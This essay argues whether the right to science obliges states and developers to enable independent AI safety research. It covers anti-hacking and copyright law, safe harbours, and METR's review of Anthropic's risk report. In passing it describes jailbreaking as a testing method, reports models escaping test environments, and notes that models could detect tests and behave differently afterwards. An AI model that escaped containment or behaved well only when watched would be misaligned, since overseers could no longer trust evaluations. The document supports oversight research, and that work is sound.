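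Collins, in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, turns this objection into three conditions for a human right to a good. Some agent must owe the good to each human being, and must wrong that person by failing to provide it. The agent must owe it independently of any specific institutional arrangements. The person, or a representative, must be entitled to enforce the claim. Collins concludes that there are no human rights to socioeconomic goods such as food or medical care, because agents can owe only what they are able to provide, and no agent can provide these goods to everyone in need.

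If a nurse's hospital in Lima uses an AI model trained in California, and nobody outside the company that developed it has tested its advice on drug doses, who has wronged her? It could be Peru, the United States, the company, or all the universities that chose to study something else.

Safety knowledge is a public good, which was a problem under Raz's theory but helps the case for the right here. A laboratory that publishes a good test for dangerous medical advice supplies it to the whole world, whereas no agent can feed everyone, because food that one person eats is not available to another. Some agents can therefore provide safety knowledge to everybody, which weakens one of Collins's reasons for rejecting the right. But this does not settle which of them must act, and each can wait for the others. Sometimes no agent can do the work alone. Collins gives the example of health care in Gaza,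 which Hamas might be unable to provide because Israel and Egypt helped to control the border that medical equipment had to cross. AI safety research has a similar problem when a university has the expertise, a government has the money and a developer has the model.

Raz rejects the idea that people must know who bears the duty before they can know that a right exists. They can know that every child has a right to education, and that somebody therefore has a duty to the child, before they have decided whether the parents or the community must provide the education.

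Henry Shue replies in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right involves three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to aid those who have been deprived. The UN's scheme of duties to respect, protect and fulfil follows the same pattern. Physical security requires police and courts as well as people refraining from violence, so if uncertainty about who must act defeats a right to food, it also threatens the right to protection from assault. Collins answers that a person can still claim the right not to be assaulted against every possible attacker, even if nobody in particular owes them protection. That seems correct, but it puts AI safety research in much the same position as policing, and few people think a claim to police protection is empty.

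Jeremy Waldron argues that a single right can generate successive waves of duties. A right not to be tortured requires people not to torture, and it also requires officials to investigate complaints and change the conditions in which torture is likely. Similarly, a right not to suffer harm from an AI system might first require the developer not to release a model it knows to be dangerous. It might then require a regulator to check the developer, and the state to let outsiders check the regulator. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use Waldron's image of waves to describe duties that pass outward to whoever is best able to help when a state fails. But the further a duty is from the original harm, the easier it is to argue that some other measure would protect the right equally well.

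Elizabeth Ashford, in *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties Imposed by Human Rights*, points out that institutions may also be needed to allocate duties not to harm. Many serious harms result from long causal chains in which few or none of the people involved can be singled out as responsible. For example, a harmful answer from a chatbot may involve the company that trained the model, another that built the product and a hospital that bought it. On Ashford's view, the right is genuine even before anyone has allocated the duties, and it requires people to reform their institutions so that somebody allocates them.

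The dispute continues, and Rettig (2022) takes O'Neill's side in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments*. Collins offers a compromise, a right that every agent fairly consider each person's access to basic goods and act accordingly. By analogy, a government would wrong its citizens if it had never asked whether anyone could check developers' safety claims, but might not if it had considered the matter seriously and chosen its own inspectors over independent researchers.

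The objection is weaker in treaty law, because the Covenant specifies who bears the duty. Peru has ratified it, so the nurse has a claim against Peru. But the model and its developer are in the United States, which has not ratified the Covenant, and Peru can owe her only what it is able to do.

### A right to institutions

Besson treats science as a participatory good, one that people can enjoy only together, and doubts that such a good can itself be the object of an individual right. On this account, each person instead has a right to take part in science, which guarantees the institutions that make participation possible. A state would then owe each person a working system of schools, universities, funding bodies and research rules, but not any particular discovery.

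This gives the duty a definite bearer and a fairly definite content, which helps answer O'Neill's objection. It is a weaker answer to Raz's doubt, since a university system costs far more than one study. But Ana also has more at stake, because scientific institutions affect her education, the medicines she takes and her ability to check what powerful people tell her throughout her life.

A state could honour this guarantee without supporting any AI safety research. Extending the guarantee to institutions for AI safety research would require showing that ordinary scientific institutions can no longer fulfil their role of contesting claims when a company controls what they need to study. This argument is an inference from Besson's account, and it depends on what universities can find out from outside the company.

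People may also have a claim to knowledge that already exists, even if nobody had a duty to produce it. Marmor argues that once a community has a common good, its members may have a right to a fair share of it or not to be excluded. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, similarly argues that individuals can have conditional rights to participatory goods, and that these are common and important. If a public laboratory has already found that a model gives dangerous advice, telling the nurse in Lima requires very little compared with doing the research. Her interest could easily justify a duty to tell her, even if it could not justify a duty to build the laboratory.

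### The researcher's interest and everyone's interest in safety

The right could instead rest on a researcher's interest in inquiring, which avoids the problem of tiny stakes. Someone who has spent ten years studying how AI systems deceive people loses a great deal if a lawsuit ends the work, whatever the forecasts of harm. That interest supports duties not to obstruct, threaten or censor the researcher, but it equally supports those duties toward someone studying how chatbots write sonnets. It is also hard to see why one person's wish to know something should, by itself, oblige a taxpayer to fund the study or a company to hand over its records.

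Everyone's interest in not being harmed supports a duty to reduce the danger by whatever means work best. Independent research may be one of them, but so may government inspection, compulsory insurance or a ban. The public can be protected without giving outside researchers any more freedom, as would happen if a regulator's own staff secretly found and fixed every serious flaw in a model. Free research can also increase the danger to the public, as it would if a researcher published complete instructions for defeating a model's safeguards.

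Raz's discussion of journalists suggests a way to combine the two interests. A journalist's right to protect sources rests on the journalist's interest in gathering information, which deserves protection because it serves the public. An AI safety researcher's right could work the same way. It would belong to an individual with something substantial to lose, and the harms the research might prevent would add to its weight. This is the most promising way to connect a public good to an individual right, because it doesn't require treating Ana's one-in-a-million interest as a large one.

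If the right matters because it benefits the public, it is weaker where the research does not serve the public. The analogy with journalism also supports protecting researchers more than it supports giving them access. A journalist who is allowed to refuse to name a source still has no general right to read a company's files.

### A universal claim on technology, and the multiplication of rights

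Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh defend a much broader view, that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. One of their five arguments starts from human rights to such things as nutrition, health and education, which sometimes only a particular technology can secure. An urgent claim to the technology can then override its owner's exclusive control, as with a drug during an epidemic. They suggest that such a claim can also arise when the technology is merely the best feasible means of securing the right.

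They recognise three difficulties with the argument. It may cover only some technologies, it doesn't specify who must act, and its force is "capped" because the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. They conclude that human rights give strong but conditional support to the universal claim, and rely on other arguments, including fairness and the shared origins of knowledge, to extend it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish material benefit from measures to control risk, so they are not arguing for a duty to enable safety research, but their reasoning could be adapted to support one. If independent testing is the best feasible way to protect people from a dangerous AI system, those people may have a claim that somebody make the testing possible. The cap would even be an advantage, since nobody has a right to a life without risk and the claim should end once the danger is acceptably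 low. But this argument rests mainly on the rights to life and health, and the right to science would only support it.

Critics worry that arguments like this multiply rights until the word means little more than "important". *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) starts from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration and proposes a new right for individuals and communities to shape the AI systems that affect them, through means such as local councils and public audits. These may be good ideas, but Article 27's right to share in scientific advancement does not obviously entitle anyone to a local AI council. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, describes a related temptation to call any weighty consideration that concerns individuals a "human right", even when it is not a right at all.

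An argument for AI safety research can rely on what an existing right now requires instead of proposing a new one. According to Raz, one right derives from another only if the original right is a necessary part of the justification. For example, the right to walk on one's hands derives from the general right to personal liberty. A researcher's claim to test a chatbot without obstruction meets this condition because it is an instance of the freedom of research in Article 15(3). A claim that the state must fund a particular safety laboratory does not meet it if the case for the claim consists of 8,000 expected harms, because that case would be just as strong without Article 15.

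## Freedom to test available AI systems and publish the results

Leaving researchers free to study AI systems they can already use is the least demanding duty that the right to science could create. It requires no state funding and does not require developers to reveal secrets. It also has the clearest basis in the treaty, because Article 15(3) protects the freedom needed for research and states must respect that freedom immediately. But many of the obstacles come from companies' contracts rather than from governments, which makes the duty harder to apply.

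### The freedom to test and the right to publish

According to paragraph 13 of General Comment 25 by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, freedom of research includes choosing one's own aims and methods, working with colleagues at home and abroad, and sharing data and analysis with policymakers and, wherever possible, the public. Under paragraph 42, the state must not interfere with the right to science directly or indirectly, and under paragraph 22, it bears a strict burden of justifying any limit on the content of research. Removing unjustified limits is one of the core obligations in paragraph 52.

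Paragraph 50 adds that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. A state that restricts publication must meet the Article 4 test. States should also ensure that any contractual restriction on publication is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest, and that it gives researchers proper credit. The words "any contractual restriction" cover a chatbot's terms of use if they make users ask permission before publishing what they find, although the mention of credit suggests that the Committee was thinking mainly of contracts with employers and sponsors.

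Paragraph 50 is less helpful against a contract term that forbids the test itself. A researcher who objects to such a term has to rely on paragraph 13, which covers the freedom to choose methods but does not mention contracts.

The international drug treaties restrict dangerous substances, but they also hinder scientists who want to study the medical uses of cannabis. In paragraph 68, the Committee treats a ban on research with these substances as a limit on the right to science, which must meet the Article 4 test. By the same reasoning, a state whose hacking law also covers AI safety researchers would have to justify applying it to them, even if applying it to criminals is sensible.

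### Anti-hacking law

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a company to sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. Many violations are also crimes. Typing questions into a chatbot one pays for doesn't look much like hacking, but safety researchers often use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its restrictions, and a developer could argue that its permission does not cover those. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI made a similar accusation when the New York Times sued it over copyright, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

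The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A developer would therefore find it harder to win a case under the Act against an ordinary chatbot tester, although the tester might still need to pay for legal advice.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to promote security. A study of whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants may not qualify, because discrimination is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne,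 which connects businesses with outside security researchers, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it by January 2026.

### The ban on circumventing copyright protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to allow research on bias in generative AI. Others, including HackerOne and a group of academics, asked the Office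 to widen the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would include other harmful outputs.

The opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, who feared that the exemption would reach any player with AI in it. They also argued that terms of use, not technical locks, were stopping the research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) shows that the Register largely agreed with them on this last point. She called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption, because the researchers had not shown that Section 1201 applied to what they did. They had named three technical barriers:

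- **Account logins.** Researchers who open a new account after a ban are still using valid credentials. Most of the district courts that have considered this do not count it as circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** A cap on how quickly users can send requests tells them to slow down, and does not require them to supply anything to get in. Researchers who space out their requests are complying with it.
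- **Safeguards against harmful answers.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass a chatbot's filters, so the filters do not control access to a work. The system does not appear to process a jailbreak any differently from another prompt.

In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in its *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* that the Librarian had accepted the Register's advice in full and refused the exemption. Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption, and Tanvi Chopra took some comfort from the refusal in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher threatened under Section 1201 for using a jailbreak can now cite the Office's reasoning. But this protects researchers less than an exemption would, and someone who breaks encryption to study a non-security problem may still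 be liable.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking for the next round on 28 October 2026 and grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027, and the exemptions will run from October 2027. It is unclear from the Office's overview whether AI research is among the ten classes.

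The 2024 refusal reassured researchers about copyright but complicated the human rights argument. A state that punishes research by statute plainly interferes with it, but the Register found that the real obstacle was private contracts, which the companies enforced themselves.

### Terms of service and account suspensions

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main system, they recorded what access outsiders could get, whether the company rewarded people who reported flaws, whether it promised not to sue researchers, and how it handled account suspensions.

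The study found that terms written to deter criminals also prohibited much ordinary safety research, including attempts to bypass safeguards, such as jailbreaks. Where companies did promise legal protection, it mostly covered research on traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the study found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

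Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they described, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the study, reported that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen and added a warning about legal action to its terms. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding the subscriptions. The research concerned plagiarism rather than safety, but a safety researcher could lose an account in the same way.

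The evidence shows that companies sometimes ban researchers, but not how often, or how much research such bans prevent. Longpre et al. drew partly on informal conversations with colleagues, and acknowledged that these left out anyone who had been deterred from safety research altogether. They warned that researchers might choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, for example by testing text instead of more provocative images. The U.S. Copyright Office was less convinced, pointing to many studies of commercial systems that had gone ahead without apparent difficulty. One team limited its tests of the Chinese chatbot Ernie because failed jailbreaks led to suspension, but reported no incidents when testing OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots.

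### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith.

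The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' access to their accounts, which a company can suspend without suing anyone. The company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, it could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process and restore the accounts of those it had wrongly penalised. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges, which only the state can rule out.

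More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting protection for independent AI testing, and a few companies made partial changes. After seeing a draft of the study, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic research on model safety. Anthropic began paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects, and Cohere permitted stress testing but did not explicitly promise not to sue. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, however, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

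In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers if someone else sues them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. However, the announcement did not mention account suspensions or name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. It mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer.

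At that time the leading developers still preferred to run their own programmes. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selected its outside testers and commissioned their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its security research policy, Anthropic told researchers to give notice before disclosing a flaw, though it said it supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. A short delay of this kind would probably satisfy paragraph 50, but a veto would be much harder to justify.

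Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. A year later, they and their colleagues urged policymakers to mandate safe harbours if companies would not adopt them, citing EU law that already protects independent research on social media platforms. In its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU also asks developers not to retaliate against independent evaluators for publishing findings, subject to conditions.

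### When enforcing the terms would breach the right

Suppose a state bound by the Covenant prosecutes a researcher for hacking because she got a chatbot to break its developer's rules. The state is interfering directly with her research, so it has to meet the Article 4 test. Preventing computer crime serves the general welfare, but the state could do this with a law that punishes theft, damage and intrusion into other people's data while exempting good-faith tests. Because this less restrictive option exists, the prosecution would probably be disproportionate.

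A lawsuit by the developer is less straightforward. The company decides to sue, but only a court, which is part of the state, can order the researcher to pay damages or withdraw a paper. A judgment against a good-faith researcher could therefore count as state interference. Without limits, this argument would make every contract lawsuit a human rights matter. Paragraph 50 supplies a limit for publication, where the standard is whether the restriction is reasonable, proportionate and in the public interest. Applying that standard to a term that forbids testing is an inference from the freedom to choose methods, and a court might reject it.

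When a developer closes a researcher's account, no court is involved, and the researcher has to rely on the state's duty to protect. The Committee's examples of that duty in paragraph 43 concern universities, laboratories and investors, not suppliers that refuse to serve a customer. A state could reasonably claim considerable choice in how to respond. Requiring developers to give reasons and offer an independent appeal would be a moderate measure, but ordering them to restore an account would go much further.

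The United States has not ratified the Covenant, so it does not bind American prosecutors or judges. The argument has more force in Germany and the United Kingdom, which have ratified it and where people use the same chatbots. Even there, a developer's terms of service may require disputes to be heard in an American court.

### Abuse, good faith and private contracts

Developers can reply that they need these terms to stop abuse, because a criminal who wants malware and a researcher testing whether a model will write it may type the same words. That justifies filters and suspending an account during an investigation, but not suing over the paper or keeping the researcher banned once the company knows who they are and what the study was for.

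Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbour would not help criminals, because anyone who relied on it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This argument is convincing for protection from lawsuits but less so for protection from account suspension, since an attacker posing as a researcher could do harm before anybody checked. Approving researchers in advance reduces this danger, but it favours those with university backing. Hobbyists, whose citizen science the Committee also protects, would have to depend on the appeals process.

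Good faith is also hard to verify, although courts regularly judge people's intentions and some cases are easy. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, for example, excludes research conducted for extortion and refers disputed cases to common practice among security researchers. AI safety researchers have fewer shared norms. Longpre and colleagues found that these researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used. The usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it may not suit AI either. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code in that time, but a developer may not know how to remove a model's tendency to deceive. This uncertainty is a reason to write clear rules and have someone independent apply them, rather than leave the decision to the company whose product the researcher has criticised.

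The remaining objection is that contracts are a private matter, because nobody forced the researcher to accept the terms and a business can normally choose its customers. But courts in many countries already refuse to enforce some contracts that harm the public interest, and paragraph 50 asks for something similar. Researchers also have less choice than most customers, because someone studying a particular model usually has to get it from its developer or from a business that the developer supplies. (Models with published weights are an exception, and Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama partly for this reason.) The objection is strongest against compulsory reinstatement, which, unlike a court's refusal to punish a researcher, makes the developer serve someone it has rejected.

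### A researcher banned after publishing a flaw

In a hypothetical case, Marta works at a public university in Spain, which has ratified the Covenant, and pays for an account with an American chatbot. She suspects that long conversations weaken its refusal to recommend dangerous doses of medicine. She runs 100 conversations of 40 messages each, and the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in 30 of them. She reports this to the developer, waits 90 days, and publishes her method and results without the exact prompts. The next day the developer closes her account. It also threatens to sue her under two terms of service, one that forbids users to bypass safeguards and one that requires its consent to publish results.

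If a Spanish prosecutor charged Marta with hacking, Spain would find it hard to defend the charge under Article 4. She used her own account, touched nobody else's data and gave the developer time to act.

If the developer sued over the paper in Spain, Marta could ask the court to apply paragraph 50. The developer has a legitimate interest in repairing the flaw before others exploit it, but it has had 90 days and she has withheld the prompts. A term that lets it block publication indefinitely goes well beyond that interest, so the court should refuse to enforce it. The developer would have a stronger case if it sued over the testing, because Marta did bypass the safeguards. She would need to persuade the court that a blanket ban on bypassing safeguards is disproportionate when a safe harbour with conditions would deter abuse almost as well. Her case would be weaker if she had published working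 prompts without warning anyone.

The ban is the hardest part to challenge. Marta would have to argue that Spain breached its duty to protect by giving her no way to contest the ban. If she could appeal, the developer could say that its software flags anyone who holds 100 conversations about dangerous doses. That would be a fair explanation if the ban had come during the tests, but it is hard to believe when the company had known about the tests for three months and banned her the day after the paper appeared.

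She could open another account, as Southen did. This would not be circumvention under the US Copyright Office's reasoning, but it would probably breach the terms again and give the developer a new reason to question her good faith. Even if she won her appeal, the developer might have replaced the model by then, leaving her unable to repeat her tests on the version she had studied.

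## Whether researchers have a claim to access that developers withhold

Marta, the researcher in the previous example, could study long conversations because the developer had sold her an account. Suppose she next wants to know why the chatbot's refusals weaken, and whether the developer's own testers noticed the problem before release. The answers are in the developer's training records and internal reports, which it declines to share. By withholding them, the developer has not stopped her from doing anything she could do before. She has a claim to see them only if the right to science extends to things that belong to someone else. The argument's third premise is that it does, and this is the hardest premise to establish.

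### The argument from the duty to protect

The developer is not a party to the Covenant, so Marta's claim has to go through the state. In paragraph 43 of General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that states must prevent any person or entity from interfering with the right to science, and its first example of interference is "preventing access to knowledge". A developer that keeps its safety findings secret arguably prevents access to knowledge, and if so, the state must adopt measures against it. The Committee did not apply the paragraph to AI developers, and the argument depends on what it meant by "knowledge" and "preventing".

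A developer's test results and its analysis of an accident are knowledge in the ordinary sense, while the weights of its model are closer to the thing that a scientist studies. A farmer who refuses to let a geologist drill in his field is denying access to rock, but he is not hiding knowledge, because nobody yet knows what the drilling would show. Paragraph 43 therefore fits a request for the company's reports much better than a request to run new experiments on the model's internal workings. For the experiments, Marta would have to rely on her freedom to choose her methods and on paragraph 46, where the Committee asks states to create an "enabling and participatory environment" for science, though neither passage deals with other people's property.

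The Committee's statement in paragraph 53 that secrecy is in principle contrary to the integrity of science gives researchers limited help. The Committee concludes from it, fairly narrowly, that states should see that conflicts of interest are "adequately disclosed and regulated". Everyone already knows that a developer has an interest in the results of its own safety tests, so disclosing the conflict would add nothing. Regulating it might require someone else to check the tests, but not necessarily Marta.

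In paragraphs 58 to 62, the Committee accepts private research as compatible with the Covenant and potentially useful. But it warns that companies can have conflicts of interest when they conduct or fund research, and that large-scale privatisation "without any other consideration" might sometimes harm the right. It also describes three problems with intellectual property: private money goes to profitable subjects, some rules limit the sharing of research information, and high prices keep people from the benefits. The limits on sharing are closest to Marta's problem. The Committee's example is data exclusivity, which for some years stops other companies from relying on the trial data that a drug company gave to a regulator. The Committee wants states to balance intellectual property with the open sharing of knowledge, especially knowledge linked to rights such as health. A finding that a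 chatbot recommends dangerous doses is clearly linked to health, but a duty to balance the two interests leaves a state free to reach many different results.

Other parts of the comment offer support to both sides. In paragraph 16, the Committee says that research data funded by states should be accessible to the public, but it sets no matching rule for data funded by companies. In paragraph 76, it says that regulating the ownership and control of data according to human rights principles is crucial, because some companies' ability to collect and exploit huge amounts of data contributes to inequality. The Committee would probably welcome a law that opened developers' safety records to outsiders, but it is much harder to show that a state without such a law is in breach of the Covenant.

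### When withholding becomes interference

**Blocking a study** is interference on any reading of the right. A developer that closes Marta's account or threatens to sue her takes away something she had. Klyman and colleagues write that many companies also block some requests and limit what their models can do "to prevent researchers from unearthing issues" of safety or trustworthiness. If that is the purpose, the company is interfering as much as if it had closed the account. But the purpose is hard to prove, because the same filter may also stop criminals.

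A developer that declines to help Marta leaves her where she was before she asked. The Committee cannot have meant that every refusal to share counts as interference, because then a historian with unpublished notes would be interfering with everyone's right to science, and so would Marta until her paper appeared. The bodies it lists in paragraph 43 include universities, schools, laboratories and scientific associations, which people often have to join or pass through to do science. Shutting someone out of an institution that admits others is different from keeping one's own records private. A developer that shared its records with friendly academics but refused its critics would be a harder case, since the Committee also tells states to stop private bodies from applying discriminatory criteria. But its examples of discrimination are gender, sexual orientation and gender identity, and it is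 a stretch to add a record of unwelcome findings.

The state may also be involved in the refusal. Trade secret law lets a company sue an employee who passes its test results to Marta, and a court that orders the employee to pay is limiting access to knowledge on the company's behalf. The state should then have to justify the limit under the Article 4 test. This is a good argument for protecting people who reveal dangers, but it would not give Marta access, because a company could keep most of its secrets with locks and passwords even without trade secret law.

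**Holding the only evidence of a public danger** differs from the historian's silence, which put nobody at risk. If a chemical company buries waste on its own land and keeps the only map, its neighbours cannot avoid the waste, did not agree to it, and have no other way to find out where it is. The company's silence helps to keep them in danger, and most people would think that the state should make it hand over the map. This argument rests mainly on the neighbours' rights to life and health. The right to science adds the public's claim to information about risks, and a reason why the company's own description of the map isn't enough, since nobody could test it.

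In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting the incidents. But voluntary disclosure by the company responsible is a weak safeguard if it is the only way the public learns of such events.

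Outsiders can find some evidence without developers' help. Marta found the problem with dangerous doses using an ordinary account. But outside testing may be losing some of its value. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can detect testing could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which customers cannot see. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise long before release, while only the company is using the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute because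 outsiders cannot test a model that only the company's staff can use.

So withholding can reasonably count as interference when the developer creates a serious danger that other people bear and the developer alone has the evidence. Even then, it follows only that someone independent must be able to see the evidence, and a competent state inspector might be enough. Marta's own claim is weaker. She can ask for a fair chance to be one of the people who examine the evidence, and she can ask to read their findings.

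### Property, trade secrets and the state's discretion

Owners of dangerous businesses have had to admit inspectors, which weakens the argument a developer may make that owning a model lets it decide who has access. Food inspectors, for example, enter private kitchens, and aviation regulators read airlines' maintenance records. These examples support access for officials better than access for researchers, because a restaurant does not have to admit every food scientist who asks. A law that opened developers' records to researchers would need a public body to decide which researchers may request which records.

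Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, because a secret can permanently lose its value once a competitor learns it. The Committee discusses patents, data exclusivity and prices, but not trade secrets. Supporters of access could apply its remark that intellectual property "has a social function" to trade secrets as well. The public gets less in return for protecting a trade secret than for granting a patent, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. The company can reply that secrecy also serves a social function by rewarding investment.

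The more practical reply is that developers can give researchers access without giving it to the public or competitors. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, accepts in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It suggests reducing these risks with software interfaces between the researcher and the system. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that the arrangements need to protect evaluators' secrets too, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. But if Marta signs a strict confidentiality agreement, she may be unable to publish her most important result.

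Another objection is that compulsory access could make companies less careful. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note on a new audit law, warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A company worried about this might run fewer tests or write less down. The usual remedy is to make testing and record-keeping compulsory too, which makes the law more intrusive. Users' conversations also contain personal information, and NTIA treats the risk to the privacy of people in the data as a separate concern. A developer that refuses to hand over such conversations may be protecting its users' rights as well as itself. Researchers can often work with records that omit names, or in a secure room, but some records should probably stay closed.

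In paragraph 85, the Committee also allows states "a wide margin of discretion" in selecting the steps they take to realise the right, so a government could choose its own inspectors over outside researchers. A state cannot do nothing, however, because the Committee requires at least four types of measure. These include effective remedies for violations and a legal framework that, among other things, harmonises intellectual property with the right to science.

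Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, warns against treating human rights as trump cards in intellectual property disputes and calls for better ways to balance the interests involved. He also finds that the right to science can serve three functions, which he calls enabling, discursive and constraining. On access to developers' records, the right has so far served a discursive function at most, because it gives people a reason to demand a law but does not replace one.

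### What METR found with access

A May 2026 review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what access can add. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines part of a report that Anthropic issued in February on the risks of its own models. That section argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The concern is that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could dramatically speed up AI progress.

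Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how it had followed up on the answers. METR also used material from an earlier review, including replies to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

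Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule much out. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It also disclosed in public documents that five had first given a different answer, and that it had gone back to them.

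Because METR could read the survey questions, it could see how weak the survey was as evidence. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. A heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the complaint from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

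METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people chose only the overall direction. Any careful reader of the public report could have raised this objection without inside information.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR based its own judgment mostly on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Access allowed METR to expose the weakness in Anthropic's argument, but if a developer used a model only internally, there would be no evidence from public use to help support the conclusion.

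METR's review was subject to a non-disclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to redact sensitive information and, while the two were still piloting the process, to veto publication. Anthropic used neither right, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, which METR did not have here.

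Four developers, including Anthropic, volunteered internal models and non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of them could have refused.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that major developers have promised evaluators access. METR, for example, received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with its staff. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed staff to change their answers, but it could not check. Evaluators can read many internal documents and still not know what the company left out. For access to produce evidence, they have to choose some of the questions and test the answers against information that the developer did not select. Otherwise the evaluation may even do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting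 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

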